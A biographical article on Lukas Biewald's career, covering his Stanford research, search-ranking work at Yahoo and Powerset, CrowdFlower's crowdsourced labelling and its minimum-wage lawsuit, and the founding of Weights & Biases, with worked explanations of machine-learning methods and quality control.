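# Lukas Biewald: his career and public views, from Stanford and CrowdFlower to Weights and Biases

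## Stanford, Yahoo and Powerset

Lukas Biewald (born 1981) is an American entrepreneur who has co-founded two companies that serve people who build machine-learning systems. CrowdFlower sold human judgements about data. Weights & Biases makes software that helps engineers keep track of their work on AI models. Before either company he studied artificial intelligence at Stanford University and worked on search engines, and those years gave him the belief on which he started CrowdFlower. In outline, his career runs as follows:

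- 1999: enters Stanford.
- 2002: takes a course with Daphne Koller, a machine-learning professor there.
- 2004: chooses a job at Yahoo, and later moves to the search start-up Powerset.
- 2007: co-founds CrowdFlower.
- 2017: co-founds Weights & Biases.
- 2019: Appen, an Australian data-labelling company, buys CrowdFlower, by then renamed Figure Eight.
- 2025: the cloud-computing company CoreWeave buys Weights & Biases.

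Published accounts disagree about Biewald's bachelor's degree. The venture capital firm Mucker lists a bachelor's in mathematics and a master's in computer science, while some online biographies put both degrees in computer science. Biewald, like Mucker, says his first degree was in math. He told the interviewer Sramana Mitra that he stayed on for the computer science master's because the job market for the class of 2003 was so poor (Mitra (2011), in *Crowdsourcing Repetitive Tasks*).

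### How a search engine learns to rank

Biewald worked for several years on search ranking, which is a good example of what machine learning involves. When someone searches for "cancer symptoms", the search engine finds thousands of pages containing those words and has to put them in order. Engineers can write the rules for this by hand, for example by adding points when the words appear in a page's title and subtracting points when the page is mostly advertising.

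A machine-learning team collects examples instead, called training data. Each example pairs a query with a page, and a person adds a label, such as "relevant" for a hospital's page about tumours or "not relevant" for a horoscope for people born in July. A learning algorithm then adjusts how much each property of a page counts towards its score, until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The resulting program, called a model, can score pages that no person has labelled. Almost everything it has learned about relevance comes from the labels, so if people label the horoscopes "relevant", the model will rank horoscopes highly.

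### Koller's course and the Othello program

As a child, Biewald had written programs that played games such as Connect Four using hand-written rules. He recalled in 2025 on the podcast Learning from Machine Learning that at Stanford he contacted Koller without an introduction to ask what she worked on, and she told him to take her class. The assignment that held his interest was a program that taught itself to play the board game Othello.

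The method was reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by acting and then seeing how things turn out. In self-play, the program supplies its own opponent. A standard version works like this:

1. The program has a function that takes any board position and returns an estimate of the chance of winning from there. At first the estimates are arbitrary, so the play is close to random.
2. The program plays both sides. On each turn it considers the legal moves and usually picks the one leading to the position with the best estimate for the side to move. Now and then it plays a random move, so that it does not keep repeating the same game.
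3. When the game ends, the rules settle who won. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0.
4. The program corrects its estimates. It moves the estimate for the final position towards the result, and the estimate for each earlier position towards that of the position after it.
5. It plays again with the corrected estimates. Both sides are now slightly stronger, so the next games contain better play to learn from.

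The fourth step corrects the estimate with this formula: new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate), where α is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the estimate is 0.5 for a position and 0.7 for the one after it, and α is 0.1, the new estimate for the first position is 0.52. A program makes an enormous number of these corrections. Knowledge of what wins also has to spread backwards from the end of the game to the opening, which is one reason such a program can look hopeless for a long time and then improve quickly.

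Biewald wrote in *Starting a Second Machine Learning Tools Company, Ten Years Later* that he put off the assignment, then spent 72 hours straight in the computer lab adjusting his Othello program while it struggled. In the middle of one night it began to improve, and it soon played better than he did. In the 2025 interview he spread the work over "a few nights", which is roughly consistent. He also said that the program made him a better player and that he had not lost a game of Othello since, though he had never faced a skilled opponent.

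The rules of Othello determine the right answer at the end of every game, but most practical problems have no such rules. For example, a person has to look at a web page to decide whether it is relevant to a query.

### Research at Stanford

Biewald was Koller's teaching assistant and then did research for her. For a time he thought of becoming a professor. Years later, when he interviewed her for his podcast in Weights & Biases' *Daphne Koller*, he said she might be the reason he was recording it.

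He was put off by how little worked. By his account, the field's now-famous NIPS conference drew a few hundred people, and the roboticists Sebastian Thrun and Mike Montemerlo had to talk sceptical graduate students into joining a self-driving car project. Outside the university, the jobs were in ranking advertisements or in finance. He interviewed at hedge funds but could not see himself spending his life on that work. He calls 2004 and 2005 the "sad part" of the story. Koller remembers the period similarly. She said the systems of 2004 did barely better than chance at detecting whether a photograph contained a dog.

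Biewald had a more specific disappointment in his own research on word-sense disambiguation, which involves getting a program to determine which meaning of a word a writer intended, such as whether "plant" is a factory or a living thing. His training data consisted of documents in which people had marked each word with a sense from WordNet, a large dictionary-like database. He found that the senses marked in one part of a document helped to predict those in another part. He thought this reflected the document's topic, since a document about gardening should use "plant" in one sense throughout. In 2020 he said on Practical AI's *Killer developer tools for machine learning* that, after months of work, he had realised his program was identifying the annotators. WordNet draws very fine distinctions between senses, and different people resolve them differently. If one annotator usually chooses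 the third sense of a word and another the first, a program can score well by identifying who marked the document, without learning anything about language.

In the same period, Vickrey, Biewald and colleagues, including Koller, avoided the need for hand labelling. *Word-Sense Disambiguation for Machine Translation* (2005) described the difficulty of labelling data as a major barrier in the field. WordNet, for example, lists seven senses of the noun "respect", several of them hard to tell apart. The team therefore used a model that predicted which French word a translator would choose for an English one, a task for which many labels already existed. The proceedings of the European Parliament contained about 27 million words in each language, and every translated sentence recorded a skilled person's choice.

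The method had two stages. Existing software first matched words in each English sentence to words in its French counterpart, which turned the translations into labelled examples. The team then trained a logistic regression model, a standard technique that turns weighted evidence into probabilities. For an English word a in a sentence s, the probability of a French translation b was

P(b | a, s) = exp(θ_b · φ) / Σ exp(θ_b′ · φ)

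Here φ lists the word's part of speech and the words up to four places on either side of it. θ_b is the list of weights the model has learned for translation b, and the sum in the denominator runs over all candidate translations so that the probabilities add up to one.

On 1,859 ambiguous words, the model chose the right translation 62.0% of the time, compared with 52.6% for always choosing the most common translation. The gain varied widely from word to word. For "rise", which French translators render in at least six ways, accuracy increased to 57.0% from a baseline of 27.9% that already accounted for part of speech. These figures are approximate because the scoring counted valid synonyms as errors, which lowered them, and left out words that the translator had dropped or merged into a compound, which raised them.

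It was harder to show that better word choice produces better translation. The team built a fill-in-the-blank test of 655 French sentences with 3,018 missing words, and adding their model to a conventional translation method raised accuracy from 82.1% to 84.6%. They had tuned the mixture of the two on the test sentences, which inflates the result a little, although nearby settings did almost as well. They had no suitable public software for trying the idea in a complete translation system. Other researchers' attempts to do so with single words had gone badly, but Carpuat and Wu (2007) reported consistent improvements by choosing among the meanings of whole phrases.

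Biewald's publication record from these years is thin. *Lukas Biewald*, an entry in a bibliographic database, lists at least six papers between 2005 and 2018, while some biographies credit him with 26 from 2004 on. The larger figure probably reflects a looser definition of a paper.

### Yahoo

In 2004 Biewald turned down Google for Yahoo because Yahoo would let him work on search algorithms. He told Mitra that the choice was a mistake. In his own accounts he worked on ranking at Yahoo, though some biographies describe the job as machine translation. He went on to lead the search relevance team for Yahoo Japan.

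His task was to move Yahoo's search engine from hand-written rules to machine learning, one country at a time. Engineers who had spent years on the rules objected that machine learning was hard to scale and deploy, and that it needed a lot of training data. Biewald, then in his early twenties, thought they were being foolish, but his own work soon showed him that they were right at least about the training data.

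He brought the same algorithm to each country, but some offices were delighted with the result and others were furious. He told Practical AI that the difference came from how seriously each office took the labelling. Yahoo's labellers in Japan were careful, so the system was easy to launch there. Those in China rushed and mislabelled many examples, which made it hard to release anything.

This is the closest thing to an experiment in Biewald's early career, since the algorithm stayed the same while the labels changed. But the countries also differed in language, web content and competing search engines, and Biewald told the story some fifteen years later without figures. His account is good evidence that bad labels can make a project fail, but we can't determine from it how much of the gap between Japan and China came from the labels.

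### Powerset

Biewald followed a mentor from Yahoo to Powerset, a San Francisco company founded in 2005 that hoped to beat Google by analysing the meaning of sentences. An ordinary search engine mostly matched the words in a query to the words on a page. If a user asked which US state has the highest income tax, it would look for pages containing "state", "highest", "income" and "tax". Powerset wanted to work out what the question meant and find a page that answered it.

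Brendan O'Connor, who worked at Powerset after college and later wrote with Biewald, described how its search worked in *Powerset’s natural language search system* (2012). Powerset licensed a language-analysis engine from Xerox's PARC laboratory and used it to work out the grammar of every sentence in its collection and extract relations from it. From a sentence such as "Microsoft bought Powerset", a system of this kind can store a buyer, an act of buying and a thing bought. Powerset analysed each query in the same way, added synonyms and more general terms, and looked for matching relations. If that failed, it used keywords instead.

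O'Connor estimated that preparing the index cost perhaps 100 times as much as preparing a keyword index. He wrote that specialists in language processing and search were "highly cynical" about the company's technical claims, and he himself usually thought Powerset had produced no serious innovation in search. He gave it more credit for its page design and for HBase, an open-source database that outlived the company.

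Google executive Marissa Mayer offered a rival explanation of how a search engine can seem clever. She said Google interpreted "GM" as General Motors but "GM foods" as genetically modified foods through brute force, by processing huge amounts of text. ABC News' *Powerset Unveils Test Version of Google-killer* reported her argument alongside Powerset's public test of May 2008, which covered only Wikipedia and Freebase, a database of facts.

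Biewald was a senior scientist and manager on the ranking side. He told Mitra that, as one of the first employees, he was the "default artificial intelligence expert". As he would have done at Yahoo, he asked for a million search results, each marked good or bad. Yahoo had contractors for that work, but Powerset had nobody, and his boss reminded him that collecting the records was his job. He put the task online and offered people five cents to judge results. He had told his boss to expect it to take six months, but about a thousand people, by his guess, did a huge portion of the work overnight.

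If each judgement cost five cents, the full million would have cost $50,000, which a venture-funded start-up could afford. The story is Biewald's own, but a slide from the University of Washington lecture *Crowdsourcing* (2012) offers some support. It shows a different Powerset microtask, picking terms out of a sentence about silver dollars, at the same price of five cents.

In July 2008, Microsoft announced that it was buying Powerset. The announcement gave no price, but press estimates put it at about $100 million. Biewald had already left to start CrowdFlower. Satya Nadella, then Microsoft's senior vice president in charge of search, wrote in *Powerset joins Live Search* that the company was buying Powerset above all for its people. He added that about a third of searches failed on the first search and first click, partly because search engines could not link related words such as "shrub"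 and "tree" or identify which "cancer" a searcher meant. A contributor to the linguistics blog Language Log welcomed the deal in *Powerset bought by Microsoft* (2008), hoping that it would bring natural-language search to the whole web.

### The lesson about labelled data

Biewald later wrote that by 2007 it was clear to him that access to training data was the biggest problem in machine learning "in every company and lab". He told Mitra in the second part of their interview that former classmates who were still graduate students were labelling large amounts of data themselves, and that when he showed them his online method, they immediately saw it was better.

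He gave these accounts after he had started a company that sold labels, so they deserve some caution. The 2005 paper does not have that problem, because he and his co-authors described labelling as a major barrier two years before he had anything to sell. Their solution was to find labels that translators had already produced during other work, at no extra cost. The paper therefore supports his view that labelling was a barrier better than it supports paying strangers five cents at a time for labels. The case for paying them rested on problems like search relevance, where no such labels existed.

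When Biewald later asked Koller what had changed between 2004 and 2018, she gave much of the credit to bigger data sets. She also named cloud computing, which let researchers run in a day what had once taken months, and a willingness to use models that are harder to train. She thought computing power had mattered at least as much as anything else.

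## CrowdFlower and the case for human-labelled data

Biewald started CrowdFlower because he believed that more and better training data would improve a machine-learning system more than a cleverer algorithm would, and that large numbers of strangers on the internet could produce that data cheaply.

### The case for more data

Biewald's belief in the value of training data came from experience. People kept promising him a breakthrough algorithm, but by his account none of them delivered one. He wrote that it was painful to watch companies pour resources into their algorithms when collecting more training data would have had a much bigger effect.

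A good reason to expect this is that a shop can rank its products with much the same published algorithms as its competitors, but nobody publishes labels for that shop's products and its customers' searches. The shop can also keep its labels when a better algorithm comes along. Other researchers saw data as the constraint too. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, cited earlier work by Banko and Brill for the point that the amount and quality of data limit performance on many language tasks.

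The case for collecting more labels weakens as they accumulate, because each extra label usually helps less. Eventually, a better algorithm helps more than another batch of labels. Biewald later admitted that he had underrated algorithms.

### From Mechanical Turk to CrowdFlower

Biewald met his co-founder, Chris Van Pelt, at Powerset, where Van Pelt designed the search engine's look and was asking colleagues one by one which designs they preferred. Biewald got him a thousand opinions online. They worked extensively with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where companies post microtasks, paid tasks that take seconds or minutes and are open to anyone who registers. Biewald spent a year moving Powerset's processes onto crowds and urging other companies in its investors' portfolios to do the same. He told Mitra that he kept having to arrange for people to manage the quality and speed of the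 work, and concluded that this could be a business.

They left Powerset around the end of 2007 and founded Dolores Labs. Some of its early projects were closer to experiments than products. Star Chamber's *Gender stereotypes and Dolores Labs* describes one in which Mechanical Turk workers recorded the race of everyone who had appeared on the cover of Sports Illustrated since 1954.

The best known was FaceStat, a website where people uploaded photographs of themselves and strangers judged them. The questions included "How old do I look?" and whether the person could win a fight with a medium-sized dog. O'Connor and Biewald (2009) reported in *Superficial Data Analysis* that the site drew more than 100,000 uploaders and more than 10 million judgements in about eight months.

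The founders also learned from FaceStat how badly a crowd's answers can go wrong. Each face had about 100 judgements, which they averaged. When they plotted perceived ages, one man's average was over 66 million years because of a few absurd entries. Another visitor got round the random selection of faces and labelled a single face "mr. cool" hundreds of times. O'Connor and Biewald could delete these entries by hand because they were obvious, but a customer buying a million labels needs protection against wrong answers that look plausible.

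The founders renamed the company CrowdFlower and presented it under that name at a TechCrunch event in 2009.

### Customers and investors

Neither founder could sell, and it took them a year to work out a pitch. They began with start-ups, the only companies willing to try the service. One of the first was Scribd, a document-sharing site with three people in its office and millions of uploaded documents to sort into categories. About 10,000 people did the work. eBay, the first big customer, used CrowdFlower mainly to check that sellers' products were in the right category.

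Raising money was harder. Biewald said on Learning from Machine Learning that advisers coached him to take AI out of his pitch, because investors thought anything related to it sounded like "a bad science project". His first round took a year and valued the company at $2 million, although it already had revenue. Gary Kremen of the dating site Match.com, who was a customer, invested $100,000 just before the 2008 crash. Travis Kalanick, who later ran Uber, called the customer-service number on the website, which was Biewald's mobile number, and then helped him raise a round of about $1 million. The venture firms Trinity and Bessemer then invested $5 million. Revenue rose from around $100,000 to between $1 million and $2 million in 2010, and Biewald expected $5 million to $10 million in 2011.

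CrowdFlower charged a fixed price for each completed item, whatever the work cost. Biewald gave Mitra the example of a company that wants to know which convenience stores in its directory still exist. One worker looks for the store's website, and a second checks the first one's work. If the store isn't online, a third phones it, and if that fails, a fourth goes there. Each step costs more than the one before, so CrowdFlower made money if most of the stores had websites and could lose money if it had to call them all.

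This example has little to do with training a model. In 2011 Biewald told Mitra that the company's three main products were checking the locations of businesses, categorising goods for online shops, and judging whether images met a site's rules. Customers could use the answers from all three as they were. In the same interview series, he called CrowdFlower the opposite of artificial intelligence, since it used people for jobs that one might expect AI to do. He later wrote that the company had made tens of millions of dollars from training data sets, and image-labelling work grew sharply in 2013 and 2014. But the early sales are stronger evidence of demand for cheap human judgement than of agreement with his view of machine learning.

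### How CrowdFlower checked the work

Anyone could post jobs on Mechanical Turk. Biewald argued that CrowdFlower's real product was quality control, and told the interviewer Mark Drapeau that customers paid for the difference between 97% and 99% accuracy (Drapeau, in *Publicyte Interviews Lukas Biewald CEO Of Crowdflower*). The system relied on gold questions, which are microtasks whose right answers the company already knows. It worked roughly like this:

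1. CrowdFlower split a job into microtasks, such as deciding whether one search result matched one query.
2. New workers answered a set of gold questions. When they made a mistake, the system showed them the right answer and explained it.
3. Those who passed moved on to real work, with more gold questions mixed in.
4. The system used each worker's score on the gold questions as an estimate of their accuracy on everything else. It warned people whose scores fell too low and then blocked them.
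5. Several workers answered each real question, and the system combined their answers.

Suppose that each microtask has four possible answers, and a worker has to get at least 7 of 10 gold questions right. For a worker who is right with probability p, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(10 − k), summed over k = 7, 8, 9 and 10

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the worker gets right. Someone guessing at random has p = 0.25 and passes about 0.35% of the time. A worker who is 90% accurate passes about 99% of the time, and one who is 70% accurate still passes about 65% of the time. The test is much worse at screening out mediocre workers than random guessers, which is one reason to keep testing people after they have started.

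Combining answers reduces the mistakes that remain. Biewald told Mitra that a customer might demand 99% accuracy when the workers were only 95% accurate. If three such workers answer a yes-or-no question and the majority wins, the result is right with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 99.3%. To reduce the cost, the company can ask two workers first and a third only when they disagree, which gives the same result with an average of about 2.1 answers per question.

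This calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently, but often they don't. If the instructions don't make clear whether an iPhone case is a good result for the search "iphone", most workers may misread them the same way, and adding more workers will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Non-experts against experts

Snow and colleagues ran the best early test of whether crowds could replace experts. They took five language tasks that experts had already labelled, posted them on Mechanical Turk, and collected ten answers for every item. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

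| Task | Combined answers of ten non-experts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the emotion in headlines | 0.69 correlation with experts | 0.60 for a single expert |
| Rating how similar two words are | 0.952 correlation with published ratings | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% accuracy | 91% to 96% agreement among experts |
| Saying which of two events came first | 94% accuracy | no expert figure for this version |
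| Choosing the sense of "president" | 99.4% accuracy | 98% for the best software |

On the headlines, it took an average of four non-experts to match one expert, but the number varied widely by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust or sadness, while surprise took nine, and even ten did not match an expert on fear. On "president", the crowd disagreed with the experts on only one of 177 examples, where the experts had wrongly marked the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

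That last result doesn't show that a crowd could handle WordNet's fine distinctions between word senses, which had led annotators to disagree and caused Biewald trouble at Stanford. The workers in this study chose among only three senses of one noun, and the differences between those senses were obvious.

Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the emotion in headlines. For five of the seven ratings, training it on one set of non-expert labels gave better results on average than training it on a single expert's labels. They suggested that this was because one set of non-expert labels could come from many people, whose individual biases partly cancelled out, while a single expert's bias affected the whole set.

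They also improved on simple majority voting by giving more weight to reliable workers. In the simplest version, the vote of a worker with accuracy a has a weight of log(a / (1 − a)). Using natural logarithms, a worker who is 95% accurate has a weight of 2.94 and one who is 60% accurate has a weight of 0.41, so the more accurate worker can outvote seven of the less accurate ones. A worker who guesses at random on a yes-or-no question has a weight of zero. A fuller version raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on the order of events.

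The authors were not neutral, since O'Connor worked for Dolores Labs, which supported the research, and they thanked Biewald in the paper for useful discussions. But they published their data and compared the crowd's labels with labels that other people had made, so I would not discount the results much for that reason. The more important limit is that they picked tasks they expected ordinary people to find natural.

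### When gold questions teach the wrong lesson

Gold questions are less reliable when most of them have the same answer, a weakness that the pass rates above do not show. If nine in ten have the answer "relevant", a worker who always answers "relevant" scores 90% without reading anything. Honest workers can also make mistakes, because they notice that "relevant" is nearly always right and start to expect it.

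Le, Edmonds and colleagues, including Biewald, measured this effect in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (2010). Workers judged product-search results from a large online retailer as "matching", "not matching", "off topic" or "spam". The correct answer was "not matching" for 82.67% of the results that counted. The team randomly assigned 255 workers to five versions of the job that differed only in their gold questions. The share of gold questions with the answer "not matching" ranged from 8% in the first version to 84% in the last.

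Workers had to complete 20 gold items before starting, then saw five more gold items for every 20 real ones. The system stopped sending people to a version once it had five trusted judgements for each result.

Individual workers were most accurate when the gold questions resembled the real results. Their average accuracy rose steadily across the five versions, from 69.0% to 79.0%, but anyone who answered "not matching" every time would have scored 82.67%. When the team combined the answers by majority vote, the most accurate version was the one whose gold questions were split almost evenly between "matching" and "not matching". It reached 87.67%, compared with 85% for the version whose gold questions were 84% "not matching".

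Le and colleagues concluded that gold questions should not push workers towards any answer. Their reasoning is sound, but the evidence is limited. Their percentages appear to come from a test set of 600 results, which would make the gap between 87.67% and 85% just 16 results. Only 25 workers passed the training in one group and 17 in the other, so a few unusually good or bad workers could account for much of the gap. They also wrote that all their measures of the combined answers peaked with the even split, but in their figures recall, the share of true "not matching" results that the crowd caught, was slightly higher with the most lopsided gold questions (92.1% against 91.9%).

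### Pay and the Otey lawsuit

The low price of crowd labour was half of Biewald's argument and also the main objection to his company. In Snow and colleagues' word-similarity task, a worker earned two cents for 30 ratings, or 60 cents an hour at four seconds a rating. Le and colleagues paid 20 cents for 25 search results, which they called an extremely high rate for Mechanical Turk. That is $2.88 an hour at ten seconds a result. Workers were paid nothing unless they passed the training, and 33 of the 149 who took it failed.

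In October 2012 Christopher Otey and Mary Greth, who had done CrowdFlower's microtasks through Mechanical Turk, sued the company along with Biewald and Van Pelt. They argued that CrowdFlower wrongly treated its workers as independent contractors and paid them less than the minimum wage. In *The Sub-Subminimum Wage*, Essif called it the first minimum-wage suit against a crowdsourcing company. According to The Nation's *How Crowdworkers Became the Ghosts in the Digital Machine*, the plaintiffs alleged that workers earned $1 to $2 an hour, while Biewald had put the figure at $2 to $3. Both figures were far below the federal minimum of $7.25, so the main dispute was whether the workers were employees.

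American courts decide whether workers are employees partly by looking at how much control the company has over the work. CrowdFlower trained its workers, tested them continually and blocked those who did badly, but they chose their own hours and could stop whenever they liked.

The court never decided the question, because the parties settled. The judge twice refused to approve their terms, partly because some of the money could have gone back to CrowdFlower. *Otey et al v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al* (2015), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the version he accepted in July 2015. The defendants agreed to pay $585,507, of which about $298,000 would go to an estimated 19,992 workers, averaging roughly $15 each. Awards ranged from $2.09 to $3,230.49, depending on past earnings. Since the settlement covered people who had earned at least $5, the smallest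 award implies about 42 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who had made $2 an hour would therefore get a total of about $2.84 an hour. The judge had seen confidential evidence about CrowdFlower's finances, which supported the argument that it could not have paid a large judgment.

Even paying these sums was difficult, because Amazon's records gave no full legal name for 3,234 of the workers. In October 2015 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected a plan that might have required some of them to show identification before collecting their money. The judge approved a revised deal in January 2016 (Penton, 2016, *Crowdsourcing Workers' Deal Edits OK'd In Min. Wage Suit*).

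Critics of CrowdFlower often quote Biewald's remark that before the internet it would have been really difficult to find someone, have them work for ten minutes and then fire them. He added that technology let you pay people a tiny amount and "get rid of them when you don't need them anymore". The Nation attributed the remarks to a 2010 talk to "young tech types", but did not name the event or describe the rest of the talk.

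The wording is callous, but it fairly describes what CrowdFlower sold. Biewald told Mitra that big companies valued the service because they could not predict how much work they would have and did not want to commit to a contract of any particular size. Critics objected to the insecurity that this flexibility meant for workers.

In an email to The Nation, Biewald replied that crowdsourcing gave opportunities to people who would never have had them, on equal terms and in a way that they chose for themselves. Some workers agreed. Rachael Jones, who made about $8 an hour on Mechanical Turk while looking after her children, feared that a defeat for CrowdFlower could crush the whole market. Biewald's point about choice applies less to Stephanie Costello, who had lost her job in the recession and made about $150 in a good week of roughly sixty hours.

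Around half of CrowdFlower's workers in 2011 received virtual goods instead of money. A Zynga player who wanted a tractor could earn the game's currency by doing microtasks. CrowdFlower paid the game company, which credited the player. Biewald told Mitra that this brought in a reliable workforce of middle-aged women. The Nation raised the concern that game credits could also attract children.

The best support for Biewald's claim about opportunity is CrowdFlower's work with Samasource, an organisation that brought online work to people in poor countries. Samasource worked out of CrowdFlower's office for a time, and CrowdFlower sent it jobs. Together they made an iPhone app on which volunteers in the United States checked the work of people abroad, so that more of the money could go to the workers. Biewald also went to Haiti with Samasource's founder, Leila Janah, after the 2010 earthquake.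 He told Mitra that 80 people turned up in suits and ties for jobs, and that when the power failed they read the instruction manuals by the light of their phones.

He said in the same interview that people in developing countries could make "a rather good living" on CrowdFlower, while in the United States it was part-time work. That may well be right, since $2 an hour buys much more in some countries than in others. But his point about developing countries doesn't apply to Otey and Greth, who were working in the United States.

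### Changes at the top and the sale to Appen

By 2011 CrowdFlower had about 50 employees and was looking for customers in finance and healthcare, where Biewald had no experience. He decided he was not the best person to run it. After a six-month search, the company hired Woody Hobbs, who had already led several businesses, as chief executive. Crowdsource Gazette (2011) reported that Biewald stayed on as executive chairman. He told Mitra that giving up control was a bit scary but had made his life much less stressful. The arrangement lasted less than a year, and he was chief executive again by March 2012.

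SiliconTap's *CrowdFlower Gathers $7.0M* reported a round led by Harmony Partners, and a $12.5 million round led by Canvas followed in 2014. Further rounds in 2016 and 2017 brought the total to about $58 million. Biewald has said that until around 2016, nearly all venture capitalists insisted that machine learning was not a market worth targeting.

Biewald was still running CrowdFlower in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He stepped down for the second time before starting Weights & Biases in 2017. CrowdFlower became Figure Eight in 2018, and in March 2019 Appen agreed to buy it for what TheTeams listed as "up to $300M". That price included an earn-out, which Appen would owe only if the business met agreed targets, so the sellers may have received less. Appen announced in 2020 that it had finished absorbing the business.

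## Weights and Biases and the case for better tools

Biewald started his second company after deciding that one of CrowdFlower's core doctrines, that algorithms don't matter, was false. He wrote this in the essay that describes his Othello program. His website dates the essay June 2019, but another listing gives June 2018, which must be right because he was introducing a product that had just become public, and Weights & Biases (2018) announced its launch on 31 May 2018. He also described Figure Eight as thriving and didn't mention its sale to Appen in March 2019.

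### Why he changed his mind

The first sign came in 2012, when Anthony Goldbloom of Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, told Biewald that neural networks were winning its contests. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple calculations, and deep learning uses many such layers. Kaggle usually gives every entrant the same training data, so these wins were probably due to better algorithms rather than more labeled data.

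CrowdFlower's image-labelling work jumped in 2013 and 2014 because deep learning had started to work on problems where earlier machine learning never had. Better algorithms made labels more valuable, and CrowdFlower profited from progress that Biewald had discounted.

Even so, Biewald told Learning from Machine Learning that he had not really paid attention to deep learning until AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016. He had played a lot of Go as a child and liked it partly because computers were so bad at it. He watched the games live and doubted the program could win. When it did, he decided he needed to become technical again. His 2018 essay does not mention the match and gives more weight to the labelling orders. The two accounts are compatible, since he could have watched the orders rise without studying what his customers did with the labels.

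Later Go programs learned without any human games, and Biewald was struck that they found good moves that generations of players had missed. The rules of Go, like those of Othello, determine who won, so a program can learn the game without human labels. That limits what the result implies for a labelling company, though it looks worse for one than AlphaGo's win. In 2018 Biewald still called training data "critically important".

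### The internship at OpenAI

By this time Biewald was in his thirties and felt out of date. He told Practical AI that he had caught himself objecting that deep learning was hard to deploy. Engineers at Yahoo had once said the same about machine learning, and he had thought them foolish. He also pretended to know what Google's neural network software TensorFlow did.

He began learning it by building things. He made robots in his garage, and he and a friend, Adrien Treuille, shut themselves in a rented house to program neural networks from scratch. He also taught introductory classes to thousands of engineers, which helped support him financially. In *How Lukas Biewald grew Weights & Biases from a side project* (2023), a profile by Insight Partners, an investor in the company, he recalled that watching a hundred very smart people struggle with the material showed him how hard it was.

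Then Biewald asked OpenAI for an unpaid internship. It was informal, and he spent it writing code for a graduate student of about 24 on a robotics project. OpenAI had plenty of computing power, but even getting a model to train on several processors at once was very difficult. It was also hard to find out what had happened in an earlier attempt to train a model. People typed their settings and results into a document or packed them into very long file names. Biewald didn't last long as an intern, because he wanted to fix these problems for everyone else.

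### What model builders lacked

Biewald now argued that the worst problem in machine learning was a lack of basic software and good working habits, whereas ten years earlier it had been training data. Ordinary programmers had seventy years of experience in finding mistakes, and tools built on that experience, while people who trained models were starting over.

One of a programmer's most useful tools is the diff, a list of the lines that differ between two versions of a program. If a shop's website starts charging too much for delivery, a diff might show that someone changed the threshold for free delivery from $50 to $500. A neural network has no such line to find, because it consists of millions or billions of numbers, and training changes nearly all of them at once. These numbers are mostly weights, which multiply the signals passing through the network, and biases, which are added to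 those signals. Weights and Biases is named after them.

A tiny network shows why comparing the numbers tells a person so little. Suppose that it multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another:

output = w₂ × w₁ × x

The output is 6x when w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, and also when w₁ = 6 and w₂ = 1, so two networks with different weights can behave identically. In a large network, it is also hard to tell by looking at the weights whether a change in them has made the model miss more pedestrians. Engineers have to compare what the models do, and to explain a difference they need to know how each model was trained.

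Biewald wrote that because of poor tools, many teams that should have been deploying a new model every day were lucky to manage two a month. He gave no data for this, and he was launching a company that sold tools. BigDATAwire (2019) described a Figure Eight report which found that practitioners still spent an inordinate amount of time cleaning and labelling data. Figure Eight sold labels, so it also had a commercial interest in the problem it reported. Both claims can be true, since a team can be short of good data and also not know which data it used last month.

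### Experiment tracking with 18 runs

The first product to catch on was experiment tracking, which automatically records the code, settings and results of every run. One early customer was Blue River, a John Deere company whose machines photograph fields and spray only the weeds. Suppose a team with a similar goal is training a model to tell weeds from lettuces. It wants to try three learning rates, which set the size of each correction, like α in the Othello formula, and three batch sizes, the number of photographs the model sees before each correction. It also has two datasets to try, the original photographs and a larger set with pictures taken at dusk. Trying every combination takes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 runs.

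The team adds a few lines to its training program, and for every run the software then saves:

- the learning rate, the batch size and any other settings
- the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the accuracy as they change over time
- the exact code
- the type of hardware and how it performed
- the version of the dataset, if the team uses a later feature called Artifacts.

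Code is a good example of why Biewald wanted the recording to be automatic. Programmers are supposed to save an official version of their code before a long run, but he found that most don't. The software therefore stores the last official version and every change made since.

The table shows three of the 18 runs, with invented results. The team has tested every model on the same 1,000 photographs, 900 of lettuces and 100 of weeds.

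| Run | Learning rate | Batch size | Data | Accuracy | Weeds missed | Lettuces sprayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 128 | original | 90.0% | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 32 | original | 94.1% | 29 | 30 |
| 14 | 0.01 | 64 | with dusk | 93.6% | 12 | 52 |

Run 3 calls every plant a lettuce, though its accuracy looks respectable. Run 4 has the highest accuracy, but it leads run 14 by only five photographs, which could easily be luck. The choice between runs 4 and 14 depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a weed is as bad as spraying a lettuce, run 4 is slightly better. If missing a weed is twice as bad, run 14 is better, because its weighted error total is 2 × 12 + 52 = 76, compared with 2 × 29 + 30 = 88 for run 4.

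Biewald made the same point about self-driving cars. A model can score well by labelling every pixel as road, because few pixels show pedestrians. Teams often realise only after many runs that they should have been checking performance on pedestrians separately, and then they want to go back to the earlier runs to check it.

To repeat run 14, an engineer opens its record, restores the code and dataset, and trains again with the same settings. The result may differ slightly because training usually involves some randomness. The record is also useful long after a model is chosen. Biewald said that if a car crashes six months after a model goes into it, its makers will want to know what they trained the model on and why they thought it was ready.

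### From prototype to half a million users

Van Pelt wrote the first prototype after Biewald said he needed a tool for his work at OpenAI. The third founder, Shawn Lewis, had written software at Google to analyze test data from its machines. He then ran a hardware start-up, where Biewald used to bring broken robots. All three told the story in Weights & Biases' *Chris, Shawn, and Lukas*.

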